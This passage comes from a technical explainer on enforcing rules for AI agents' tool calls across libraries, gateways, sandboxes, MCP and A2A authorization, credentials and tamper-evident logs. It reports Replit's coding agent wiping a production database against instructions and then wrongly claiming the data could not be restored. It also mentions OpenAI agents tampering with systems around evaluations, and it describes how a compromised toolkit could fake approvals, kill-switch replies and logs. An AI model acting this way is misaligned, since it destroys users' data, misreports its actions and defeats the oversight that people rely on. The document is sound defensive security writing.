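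The model judge is far slower. On a conventional system, Son measured 332 to 556 milliseconds per judgement, depending on the model. Inside Anima OS, with a different and fuller set of prompts, the average was 2.6 seconds, because the system processes each prompt one token at a time. All agents share one copy of the model, which judges one call at a time. If 100 copies of the support agent each proposed a call at once, the last would wait about 36 seconds at 358 milliseconds per judgement, and more than four minutes at 2.6 seconds.

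Separation also affects what the agent learns from a denial. The airline gates explained each rejection, but a sandbox may return only a refused connection. The support agent might mistake that for an outage and retry, and a circuit breaker would count each refusal as a failure of the mail system. The company can reduce this problem by repeating the sandbox's rules in the library. The library then explains the denial, and the sandbox enforces it if the library fails.

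The extra layers also add operational work. A list of permitted domains goes out of date when a supplier changes its addresses. If the gateway fails closed, a crash stops every agent that depends on it. Microsoft's toolkit and OpenShell keep separate logs, so investigating one email means matching records from both. According to Tigera, each OpenShell sandbox enforces its own policy file, and the package for running OpenShell on Kubernetes is experimental and not meant for production. Docker instead offers a central console for its rules. A gateway does let an administrator change its policies without restarting the agents.

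Finally, data can still leave through any permitted destination. The support agent has to send Ana's record to the model provider so that the model can answer her. A rule that names only the provider's domain can't distinguish the company's account there from a stranger's. A shared folder can carry data from one sandbox to another. Son also leaves out of scope any information leaked through the timing or size of calls, and any data that agents exchange through shared memory.

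These drawbacks and gaps are reasons to put each rule in the layer most isolated from the agent that can express it. For the support agent, the sandbox would allow connections only to the model provider and a forwarding gateway, which would check that each email goes to the customer on the ticket. The library would still be useful for rules that depend on the conversation and for explaining denials to the model.

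| Placement | What it sees | What it can stop | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library in the agent's process | Tool names, arguments and the run's history | Any forbidden call made through a wrapped tool | Developers wrapping every tool, and no hostile code in the process |
| Sidecar that the agent has to consult | The calls and context that the agent sends it | Forbidden calls by an agent that asks first and obeys | The agent's code asking about every call |
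| Gateway that forwards calls | Tool names and arguments, plus facts it looks up itself | Any forbidden call to the systems behind it | Network rules that close every other route, and a gateway the agent can't reconfigure |
| Sandbox with network rules | Files, processes and connections | Access to unlisted files and destinations, including by scripts | The kernel or hypervisor, and a short list of permitted destinations |
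| Tool-aware kernel, as in Governed MCP | Tool names and arguments | Forbidden calls on every route that leads through the gateway | The kernel, the WebAssembly software, and the accuracy of the rules and the model judge |

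## Guarantees from protocols and from the systems that receive the calls

A gateway controls the support agent's email only while network rules block every other route to the mail system. A check on the mail server works without those rules, because the server must accept each request before an email goes out. The check therefore covers the agent's tool, the nightly summary and any script that nobody knew about.

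A protocol-level guarantee works only if the receiver has the facts that the rule depends on, either in the request or in its own records.

### A database account that cannot delete

In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an administrator can set up an account with no right to delete in two lines:

```sql
CREATE ROLE support_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON customers TO support_agent;
```

The first line creates the account and the second lets it read the customer table. PostgreSQL refuses any table operation that nobody has granted to the account, so a DELETE command fails with a "permission denied" error.

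The administrator still has to look for indirect ways an account could delete data. An account that owns a table can drop it. An account can also inherit rights from a group. Some stored functions run with their owner's rights instead of the caller's, so permission to call one may amount to permission to delete.

The right to update records can be nearly as dangerous as the right to delete them, because an agent that can't delete Ana's record could still blank out every field in it. If the agent has to correct addresses, PostgreSQL can limit its updates to the address column. The agent could still give every customer the same wrong address, but it couldn't change their balances.

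### Tokens limited by scope, audience and lifetime

Online services usually identify a caller by an access token, a string that the caller attaches to each request. MCP's authorization scheme uses OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. In the exchange that Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes, the client (the agent's software) sends a request without a token. The server rejects the request and indicates where to get a token. The client then opens a browser, a person approves the access, and an authorization server issues the token.

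Many authorization servers issue tokens as signed data. The contents of one for the mail system might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.ourcompany.example",
  "sub": "support-agent",
  "aud": "https://mail.ourcompany.example/mcp",
  "scope": "mail:send",
  "exp": 1796464800
}
```

The mail server checks the signature and then the fields. The scope (`scope`) lists the permitted kinds of action, so this token can be used to send mail but not to delete a mailbox. The audience (`aud`) names the one server that should accept the token, so the database should reject it. The expiry time (`exp`), here 10:00 UTC on December 5, 2026, limits how long a thief could use the token. If a token lasts 15 minutes and the mail server accepts ten emails a minute from each account, a thief can send at most 150 emails with it.

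Anyone who holds such a token can use it. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) includes plans to finalise support for a method that ties a token to a private key, so that a thief would need both. Hostile code inside the agent's process could still send requests if it could use the key.

### What the current MCP specification requires

The current version of MCP dates from July 28, 2026, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) schedules the next for March 30, 2027. The specification marks requirements with MUST, recommendations with SHOULD and options with MAY. Its relevant parts are the authorization page, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) and *Authorization Security Considerations* (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

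| Subject | Required | Recommended or optional | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Servers with tools need "proper access controls" | Using MCP's authorization scheme at all | A definition of "proper" |
| Audience | Servers using the scheme reject tokens meant for other servers | | |
| Scope | Clients treat the scopes a server demands as authoritative | Clients request only the scopes they need | A standard list of scopes |
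| Lifetime | Servers using the scheme reject expired tokens | Short-lived tokens | A maximum lifetime |
| User consent | Some proxy servers obtain consent for each new client | A person can deny any tool call | A standard proof that a person approved a given call |
| Attestation | | Authorization servers may demand it in one special case | Proof of what software runs at the other end |
| Rate limits | Servers limit tool calls | | A number |

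Attestation is cryptographic evidence, often from hardware, of which software a machine is running. MCP mentions it only for clients that receive their authorization on the user's own machine, where another program could impersonate them. Under MCP, clients should also name themselves in each request, but the server gets no proof that the name is true. A March 2026 draft at the IETF, which develops internet standards, includes attestation services in its model for managing agents' identities.

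A mail server can reject tokens meant for other servers without relying on the agent. But it can't observe whether the client showed its user a confirmation prompt, so the prompt is application-layer governance. That would still be true if the next version of the protocol changed the prompt requirement from SHOULD to MUST.

A server can request the user's confirmation itself. In the simplest version, the server has to rely on the client's report that the user accepted. Alternatively, the server can send the user to a web page. If the server controls that page and checks who is using it, the server can withhold the action until the right person approves.

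Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not follow the current rules, so a company can't assume that every server does. The company can check whether a server enforces the audience and lifetime rules by sending it an expired token and a token meant for another server. A conforming server that uses MCP's authorization scheme rejects both. The test doesn't apply to servers that communicate with the agent through a local process rather than over the web, because they should take their credentials from the environment.

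Permissions also tend to grow. When a token lacks a scope needed for a request, the server should name the missing scope, and a client acting for a user should try to get a new token. Under the Model Context Protocol, the client should request its earlier scopes along with the new one so that it doesn't lose access. An agent that once needed to delete a file may therefore keep that permission for later jobs. The company can prevent this by configuring its authorization server never to grant the agent certain scopes, even if a user approves.

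The browser step suits a person at a keyboard better than a support agent that runs overnight. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) describes an extension that lets an organisation manage employees' access centrally, so that each person logs in once. Soria Parra and Delimarsky list support for agents that act for an absent user, or that pass narrower authority to sub-agents, as work for future versions. In *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, Tigera similarly complains that the July version still leaves agents' identities, delegation and authorization of individual requests outside the specification.

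The July version also removed sessions, so a server that needs to keep data between calls now gives the client a handle, such as "draft-17". The guidance on tools calls a handle "a name, not a capability", meaning that knowing the handle shouldn't be enough to use it. The mail server should check on every call whether the caller may send draft-17. Otherwise, another customer of the same mail service could find the handle in a log and send the draft.

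Rate limits at the server count all of an account's calls, including those from scripts and forgotten copies of the agent, but they don't prevent every duplicate. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client that loses its connection during a call has to send the call again with a new request ID, so the mail server can't use that ID to recognise a second copy of Ana's invoice. The server could instead require an invoice number with each email and refuse to send the same invoice twice.

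### What A2A 1.0 adds

A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol that lets one agent hand a task to another, often at a different company. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) describes version 1.0, released in March, as the first stable version. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) warns that almost everything in guides from 2025 is now wrong in its details.

Suppose the company's support agent asks a payment firm's agent to refund Ana. The support agent first reads the other agent's card, a file that lists that agent's skills and how to authenticate. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), the card can state which scopes each skill needs, so asking about a refund could require less authority than issuing one. The support agent obtains the credentials outside the protocol.

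*A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that the receiving agent must authenticate each request and decide what the caller may do, but each implementation sets its own rules for that decision. A2A therefore guarantees that a conforming payment agent identifies the calling account, but the payment firm still has to write the rule that this account may refund at most $100.

Version 1.0 also lets an agent stop partway through a task and ask for authorization. The payment agent could do this whenever a refund exceeds the limit. If it then requires a credential that only a manager can obtain, the support agent's software can't skip the step.

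Cards can be signed, and clients should verify the signatures. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the card and that it hasn't been altered since. It doesn't show that the payment agent works as the card describes, or that it runs the software its owner intended. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists support for mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates when they connect. The certificates identify the two parties but also don't show what software they run.

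### Certificates tied to a list of tools

An access token limits what the support agent can do at one server, but not which other tools it has. If an update gives the agent a shell, its tokens for the mail system and database remain valid. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, March 2026) calls this silent capability escalation and proposes a certificate that stops working when the agent's tools change.

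The certificate names the agent, its model and every tool it may use. Each tool's entry includes a version, its permissions and a hash. The issuer hashes the whole list and signs the certificate. When the agent requests access to something, the verifier goes through four steps:

1. It checks the signatures from the agent's certificate back to a trusted issuer.
2. It hashes the agent's current tool list and compares the result with the hash in the certificate.
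3. It checks that the agent's trust level is high enough for what it wants to use.
4. It checks that nobody has revoked the certificate.

If any step fails, the verifier denies access. The signature checks take about 0.1 milliseconds.

Zhou proves that if the two hashes differ, the agent gets no access. Zhou also proves that a sub-agent's trust level, permitted models and request rate can't exceed its parent's, and that each delegation reduces the number of further delegations allowed. These proofs assume that nobody can forge signatures or find two tool lists with the same hash.

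The comparison also needs the agent's true tool list. If the agent's own process supplies the list, hostile code in that process could send the approved list while using a shell that isn't on it. The mail server couldn't detect this, because it receives only email requests. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, such as the name, version and input format, so a supplier could change the underlying code without invalidating the certificate.

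Another result is that compromised agents working together can reach only what each could reach separately. This doesn't prevent the leak when the company splits its support agent in two, because the billing agent is allowed to read customer records and the reply agent is allowed to send email, which is all the leak requires.

Zhou's certificate names a model, but Zhou points out that "signing proves attribution, not computational fidelity". An agent could run a different model and sign its output with a valid key. To detect this, a verifier can repeat some of the agent's past requests with the declared model and compare the answers. This check is only statistical. If the agent passes *n* independent checks, then with 99% confidence the share of requests on which it would fail is at most:

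1 − 0.01^(1/*n*)

The bound is about 9% for 50 checks and about 0.9% for 500. The reasoning is the same as for Microsoft's 45 blocked attacks, and it has the same weakness against an attacker who chooses when to act. If a substituted model behaves differently on only one request in 10,000, 50 random checks have about a 0.5% chance of including such a request.

The same model doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt either. Zhou ran nine models several times on the same prompts, with settings meant to make the output repeatable. Two answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same character in 98.7% of positions on average, but two from Kimi K2.5 matched in only 16.9%. Answers from different models matched in 11.4% on average. A strict threshold would therefore flag a Kimi agent even if its model hadn't been changed, and a loose one could miss a substitution.

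In another experiment, Zhou added hidden backdoors to three small open models. Ten checks detected an average of 99.1% of the altered models. But the alterations also changed the models' ordinary answers so much that only 5.7% of characters matched the originals. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether the checks would detect a backdoor that doesn't change ordinary answers.

### Hardy's confused deputy

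If a hidden instruction causes the support agent to email the customer list to a stranger, the agent's software attaches a valid token and, if the system uses signatures, signs the request. The signature shows which agent sent the request and that nobody altered it on the way, but not whether sending the list was wise or whether anyone at the company wanted it sent.

Norm Hardy named this kind of failure in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using a case from a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there could write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics in it. The directory also contained the company's billing records. A user asked the compiler to save debugging output and named the billing file as the destination, and the compiler overwrote the records. The operating system had checked the compiler's permission correctly, but the compiler used that permission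 for a user who didn't have it.

Hardy's solution was capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a resource and grant permission to use it. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler, and the file's name alone would no longer have been enough.

The support agent is in the compiler's position if it holds one token that can read every customer's record. When Ana writes in, the agent uses the company's authority to answer her, and it can use the same authority to fetch Ben's record if a message asks for it. The help desk could instead verify Ana's identity and give the run a token that works only for her record and her email address. The database would then refuse a request for Ben's record even if a message had persuaded the model to make it. This works only if the help desk identifies customers reliably and the database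 and mail server can enforce such narrow tokens.

MCP addresses a narrower version of the confused deputy problem, in which a proxy server connects many clients to an outside service under one shared identity. A malicious new client could exploit a user's earlier approval of that identity. The specification therefore requires these proxies to get the user's consent for each newly registered client. It also forbids servers from passing a client's token to another service. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) reports that the July version turned lessons from such failures into requirements. These rules restrict servers and clients, so they don't help when the confused deputy is the model.

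### Replit's agent and a production database

An agent with valid authority can also do damage without an attacker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but according to his posts at the time, it ran a command that wiped the production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then reported that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin restored it.

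Lemkin's instruction was text in the prompt, so it enforced nothing. Checking the agent's credential wouldn't have helped, because the agent was allowed to use that database. A circuit breaker would have been too late, since one command did the damage. A policy check could have stopped the command if it had detected the effect, but tools that update a database's structure can delete data without the word "delete" appearing in the command. Requiring approval for every command that touched the production database could have worked if Lemkin had read the request carefully.

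The database would have refused the command if the agent's account had lacked the right to remove data. But a coding agent needs to create and remove tables while it builds an application, so Lemkin would have had to withhold rights that the agent used every day. The practical solution is to give the agent those rights on a separate development database and no credential for the production one. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of the two databases. A sandbox that blocked connections to the production database would have added a second barrier.

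### Permissions that are too broad

A receiver's permissions are often much coarser than the rule a company wants. For example, the usual permission to send email covers every recipient. MCP lets a server base the required scope on a call's arguments, so the company's own mail server could require a special scope for sending to non-customer addresses. With an outside service such as Slack or a bank, the company has to use whatever scopes the provider offers, but a gateway that forwards the calls can apply the finer rule.

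Even a precise permission doesn't contain the user's purpose. If a token allowed the agent to email only Ana, the mail server would still accept the email that includes the staff note about her rudeness. The server doesn't receive the conversation, and probably shouldn't, because the conversation contains private data.

The receiver will also enforce a badly chosen grant as written. An August 2026 IETF draft explains one way such grants arise. The person who creates an agent usually isn't authorised to issue credentials for the systems it will use, so in practice all the agents in an installation share one credential. If the company's billing agent needs to delete duplicate invoices, the shared account has to allow deletion, and the support agent can then delete invoices too. The database's log would attribute a deletion to the shared account without showing which agent made it.

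## What remains at risk when the enforcing layer is compromised

Most attackers discussed so far control what the model writes or some code that runs beside the toolkit. Most published guarantees do not cover an attacker who controls the software that enforces the rules. For example, Palumbo and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent behaves, but they assume that FORGE's interception code and monitor are intact and that no policy lets the agent modify them.

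The attacker could be an outsider, an employee or the agent itself. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026), OpenAI reported that in July some of its agents tampered with company systems in activity targeting the automated evaluation of its models.

### The policy files

If an attacker can edit the support agent's policy files, the toolkit keeps running but enforces the attacker's rules. One changed line could allow email to any address. The toolkit would still check every email and log an ordinary "allow" for each. Spending caps and approval requirements would fail too if the toolkit reads them from the same files. The database would still block record deletions, and a forwarding gateway with its own copy of the email rule would still reject email to strangers' addresses, unless the stolen login can also change their settings.

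Signing policies is a defence against unauthorised edits to them. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) describes an enforcer that runs in a protected area of the processor. People and build systems sign each policy outside that area, and the enforcer checks the signature before using the policy. An attacker without the signing key could still restore an old policy that has a valid signature but lacks newer restrictions. *ACLE-MCP* (2026), a design for controlling access to remote tools, handles this by attaching a signed policy version to each permit and refusing access if the policy has reverted to an earlier version.

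A signature shows who approved a policy, but the policy may still be bad. Microsoft's list of risks that its toolkit doesn't remove includes policies that are valid in form but too permissive.

### The toolkit package and its dependencies

A malicious release of the Agent Governance Toolkit, or of any package it loads, runs inside the agent's process with the same access as the agent's own code. Microsoft's threat model assigns policy checks, the kill switch and circuit breakers to three different parts of the toolkit, but if all three share a process, hostile code there can disable them together. It can skip the check, raise the caps and keep the breaker closed.

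The kill switch fails too, because the operator's command goes to compromised code, which can return "terminated" without stopping anything. The operator would have to stop the container from outside and revoke the agent's credentials.

Hostile code can also read every credential in the process, including those left over from earlier tasks. Microsoft plans to revoke credentials automatically when an agent changes tasks. Until then, it recommends short-lived credentials from an external secret manager.

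### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs call many companies' language models through one interface. On March 24, 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public index where Python programmers get packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to a compromised release of Trivy, a security scanner, which exposed a token for publishing packages.

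The malicious code collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent them to the attacker. In the second version, it ran whenever Python started, even during installation. It could run without a tool call, so a policy check on tool calls could not have stopped it.

A bug exposed the malware in LiteLLM 1.82.8 by making it start copies of itself until it crashed the computer of an engineer at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research agents. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that an MCP plugin in the code editor Cursor had pulled in that version as a dependency, without the engineer choosing to install it.

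PyPI received 13 reports and quarantined the malicious LiteLLM versions 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. By then, users and automated systems had downloaded them more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives a shorter exposure of about 40 minutes. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version automatically. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the malicious versions.

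LiteLLM's official Docker image was not affected, because it uses fixed versions of its dependencies. A lock file, which records the exact version and hash of each package, gives other programs the same protection. PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", such as refusing any release less than three days old. A three-day wait would have avoided both compromised versions, but it delays urgent security fixes unless someone makes an exception for them.

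FutureSearch argues that Trusted Publishers would have prevented the attack. This PyPI feature replaces long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones tied to a particular build process. It would have made the stolen token useless. But LiteLLM believes the compromise began with a scanner in its own build process, so the attacker might still have been able to publish from there.

A similar attack hit Microsoft's agent-framework package, which is separate from its governance toolkit, on November 17, 2026. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) reports that two malicious versions appeared on PyPI that evening and were gone within 55 minutes of the first upload. The package gets about 41,000 downloads a week. The cause of the compromise was still unconfirmed that day. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the malware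 stole credentials for Microsoft's cloud and for build systems.

### The same compromise with two different credentials

Suppose the company has 50,000 customers, an attacker fully controls the support agent's toolkit, and no gateway or sandbox limits what the attacker can reach. The damage to the database then depends on the agent's credential.

In the first case, the credential allows reading, changing and deleting data in every table. The toolkit's rules had limited the agent to looking up one customer at a time and required approval for deletions. Without those rules, the attacker can copy every customer's record, invoices and staff notes, change the account numbers for refunds, and then delete all of it. The credential never expires, so the attacker has access until someone notices and revokes it. Even if the deleted records are restored from backups, the attacker still has the copies.

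In the second case, the credential allows only reading the customer table, and it expires after 15 minutes.

| What the attacker can do | Broad credential | Read-only credential for one table |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the customer table | Yes | Yes |
| Read invoices and staff notes in other tables | Yes | No |
| Change or delete records | Yes | No |
| Use a stolen copy of the credential the next day | Yes | No |

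Until the compromise, a test of the two agents' behaviour would find no difference, because the toolkit blocks unapproved deletions in both. The application-layer rules made the damage in the last three rows of the table less likely, but the credential always determined how much damage was possible.

The first row is the same in both columns because 15 minutes is long enough to copy all 50,000 records. The company could put a service in front of the table that returns at most ten records a minute to the agent's account. As with the stolen mail token, a thief would then get at most 150 in those 15 minutes.

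While the compromised toolkit is running, the 15-minute expiry won't reliably cut off the attacker's access until the company stops issuing new credentials. The agent starts a new run for each ticket, and each run brings a new credential. On a day with 10,000 tickets, the attacker would almost always have a valid one. At the account's limit of ten records a minute, copying the whole table would take about three and a half days, which gives the company time to notice. If the limit applied to each credential instead, the attacker could collect credentials and finish much sooner.

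### A gateway that holds the keys

A gateway that adds the real API keys to outgoing requests, as OpenShell's does, protects the keys from a compromised agent but also collects them in one place. An attacker who controls the gateway gets the support agent's access to email, Slack and the database, and the access of every other agent that uses the gateway. Software that connects to many services concentrates access in the same way, even when it runs as a library. LiteLLM's attacker "just compromised one package and got the keys to everything," according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* on Mozilla.ai's blog.

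*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) divides the gateway's work among several components. When the agent reads an invoice, the gateway stores it and gives the agent only a reference, such as INV_42, and a short summary. When the agent wants to send the invoice, a policy engine approves one exact request. A separate executor, the only component that can call the mail system, checks that the request still matches the approval, then fetches the invoice and sends it. If the agent's software changes the recipient after the approval, the executor rejects the request.

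Ma and Schmid also set out what fails when an attacker controls each component:

| Compromised component | What fails |
|---|---|
| Agent's own software | Nothing beyond what the summaries reveal and the policy permits |
| Gateway | Secrecy of the data; the gateway can also misdescribe requests |
| Data store | Secrecy of the data, and possibly the link between a reference and its file |
| Policy engine | Authorization, because it can approve forbidden requests |
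| Executor | Authorization completely, and secrecy of the data it sends |

Splitting the work prevents an attacker from getting everything by compromising the data store or the policy engine alone. The executor is still a single point of failure for actions, so the mail system needs to enforce limits on the executor's credential, just as it would on the support agent's if that agent sent email directly.

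### The approval channel

Suppose an employee has to approve each deletion, and the toolkit both shows the request and records the answer. A compromised toolkit can show a request to delete one old attachment and then delete something else. It can also record an approval that nobody gave. Human review then fails completely, but a deny rule enforced outside the toolkit still works if no approval can override it. *AGATE* (2026), a system for checking tool calls, therefore includes the genuine delivery of approvals in its trusted computing base.

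*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes a confirmation in the agent's own interface from a grant issued by an authorization server. In Zhao's invented example, a company claims that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a user's confirmation and the mail gateway recorded the delivery, but the authorization server has no matching grant. The confirmation shows only that the agent's interface logged a click under the user's account.

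Zhao's example policy requires a grant that names the recipient and the hash of the attachment. If the mail gateway refuses any email without such a grant, a compromised toolkit can't invent an approval or reuse a real one for a different file. The authorization server also has to show the employee the recipient and the actual file. Otherwise the employee may approve a real grant based on a false description from the toolkit.

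### What a hash-chained log can show

An attacker who controls the toolkit will probably want to hide what happened, and the toolkit usually writes the log. Many logs therefore use a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

If someone changes entry 2 in a log of 100 entries, the stored hash for entry 2 no longer matches. Correcting that hash breaks the match at entry 3, and so on to the end. But an attacker who can rewrite the whole log can recompute all the hashes and produce a chain that verifies. The attacker can also delete the most recent entries. *BioFirewall* (2026), on screening AI-assisted genome design, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a shortened log looks like one that never had the deleted entries.

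A copy of the latest hash, kept where the attacker can't change it, reveals both kinds of tampering in the entries it covers. The interval between copies determines how much an attacker can tamper with unnoticed. If the company copies the hash once an hour and handles 10,000 tickets a day, an attacker could rewrite the records of about 400 tickets just before the next copy. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots, suggests copying the hash after every privileged action when the stakes are high. The outside copy should also have a different administrator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that a log kept within the operator's own systems still requires trust in the operator.

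The hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the toolkit wrote it. Suppose the compromised toolkit emails the customer list to a stranger and logs "sent invoice to Ana". The chain then protects the false entry from later changes. The chain also stays valid if the toolkit logs nothing. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a system for tamper-evident agent logs, states that the system doesn't guarantee that every event reaches the log.

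Zhao proves that better analysis of the agent's records can't close this gap. Suppose an agent sends two approved emails and a third without approval, and leaves the third out of its log. The log is then identical to the one it would have produced by sending only the two approved emails. An auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, and so can't certify that the agent sent no unapproved email.

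A second record, kept by a system the attacker doesn't control, solves much of this problem. If the mail server recorded three deliveries and the agent's log shows two, the log fails to account for one email. Zhao cites an experiment with 28 omissions and false entries, in which a hash chain over the agent software's own log flagged none and a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. Yet *Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the software running the agent wrote the record.

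The second record won't show which agent sent the third email if the agents share a mail account. It also can't include actions that never passed through the server, such as copying a file to another machine.

### The keys

The damage from a stolen key depends on what other components accept from it. In *CONTINUITY* (2026), the stages of an agent's pipeline sign the security information they pass along. An attacker who steals a stage key can impersonate that stage, but later checks may still reject the result. With a root key, the attacker can start a signed chain that every later stage accepts, so all the guarantees that rest on that key fail.

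For the support agent, the authorization server's token-signing key is a root key. A thief could use it to create a token for any account, with any scope and any expiry time. The mail server would accept the token because its signature is valid, so the theft would defeat the protocol-level guarantees that depend on tokens. The mail server would still enforce its own rules, such as a ban on sending the same invoice twice. The database account would still have no right to delete if the database uses its own logins instead of these tokens.

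A key for signing log entries matters less, but an attacker who has it and can write to the log could produce a convincing false history. Keeping keys in hardware prevents hostile code from copying them but not from using them, so the company also has to limit what the machine may sign.

### What each defence assumes

Each of the main defences protects against some compromises only because something else stays intact:

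| Defence | What it prevents | What has to remain true |
|---|---|---|
| Signed policies | Edits to the policy files | The enforcer still checks the signatures |
| Separate owners for policy and agent | One stolen login changing both | The two have no administrator in common |
| Attestation | An altered enforcer passing as the approved one | The approved release is clean and the hardware is sound |
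| Outside log storage | Unnoticed changes to old entries | The attacker can't alter the outside copy, and someone compares the two |
| Revocation by the credential issuer | Further use of stolen credentials | Someone notices the theft, and the receiving systems apply the change |
| Limits at the provider | Losses above a fixed amount | The agent's account can't raise the limit |

*EHV* overstates what signed policies can do. It claims that if an attacker breaches the enforcer, no actions are permitted, because the signing keys are kept elsewhere. Without the keys, the attacker can't publish a false policy, but an attacker who controls the enforcer can ignore the real one. The design does better on auditing because a separate component outside the protected area verifies the records, though it can only check the records it receives.

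ACLE-MCP splits control of its policy between the company, which decides what its user has authorised, and the tool provider, which decides which software states and connections are acceptable. A permit covers only what both allow, so an attacker who loosens one policy is still bound by the other. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar separation to agents that start jobs on supercomputers. It assumes that an attacker may control the gateway, including the check on new jobs. Each job therefore runs under an account that the agent can't use, and the system recomputes results from the program's output instead of trusting the agent's report. A permitted job can still compute the wrong thing.

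Attestation would let the mail gateway refuse requests from a machine whose toolkit doesn't match the approved version. A chip on the machine signs a hash of the software the machine loaded, and the gateway compares the hash with a list of approved builds. But if the company had built its toolkit with the malicious LiteLLM release and added that build to the list, the machine would have passed the check. Like the startup check in Microsoft's toolkit, this kind of attestation also misses changes made in memory after the software loads.

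Revocation doesn't rely on any software on the agent's side, so it works even if the attacker controls the toolkit and the gateway. It may not take effect immediately, though, because a mail server that checks signed tokens without contacting the issuer may accept a revoked token until it expires. With 15-minute tokens, the delay is at most 15 minutes, provided the issuer also stops renewing them. Long-lived secrets remain usable for longer. FutureSearch warns that the credentials stolen through LiteLLM stay valid until their owners replace them, which requires the owners to know they installed the package.

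Limits at the provider work even before anyone notices a compromise. If the bank refuses to pay more than $2,000 a day in refunds from the support agent's account, a compromise that goes undetected from Friday to Sunday can cost at most $6,000 in refunds. This is true even if the attacker controls the toolkit, the gateway and the log, as long as changing the limit requires a login that isn't stored in any of them.
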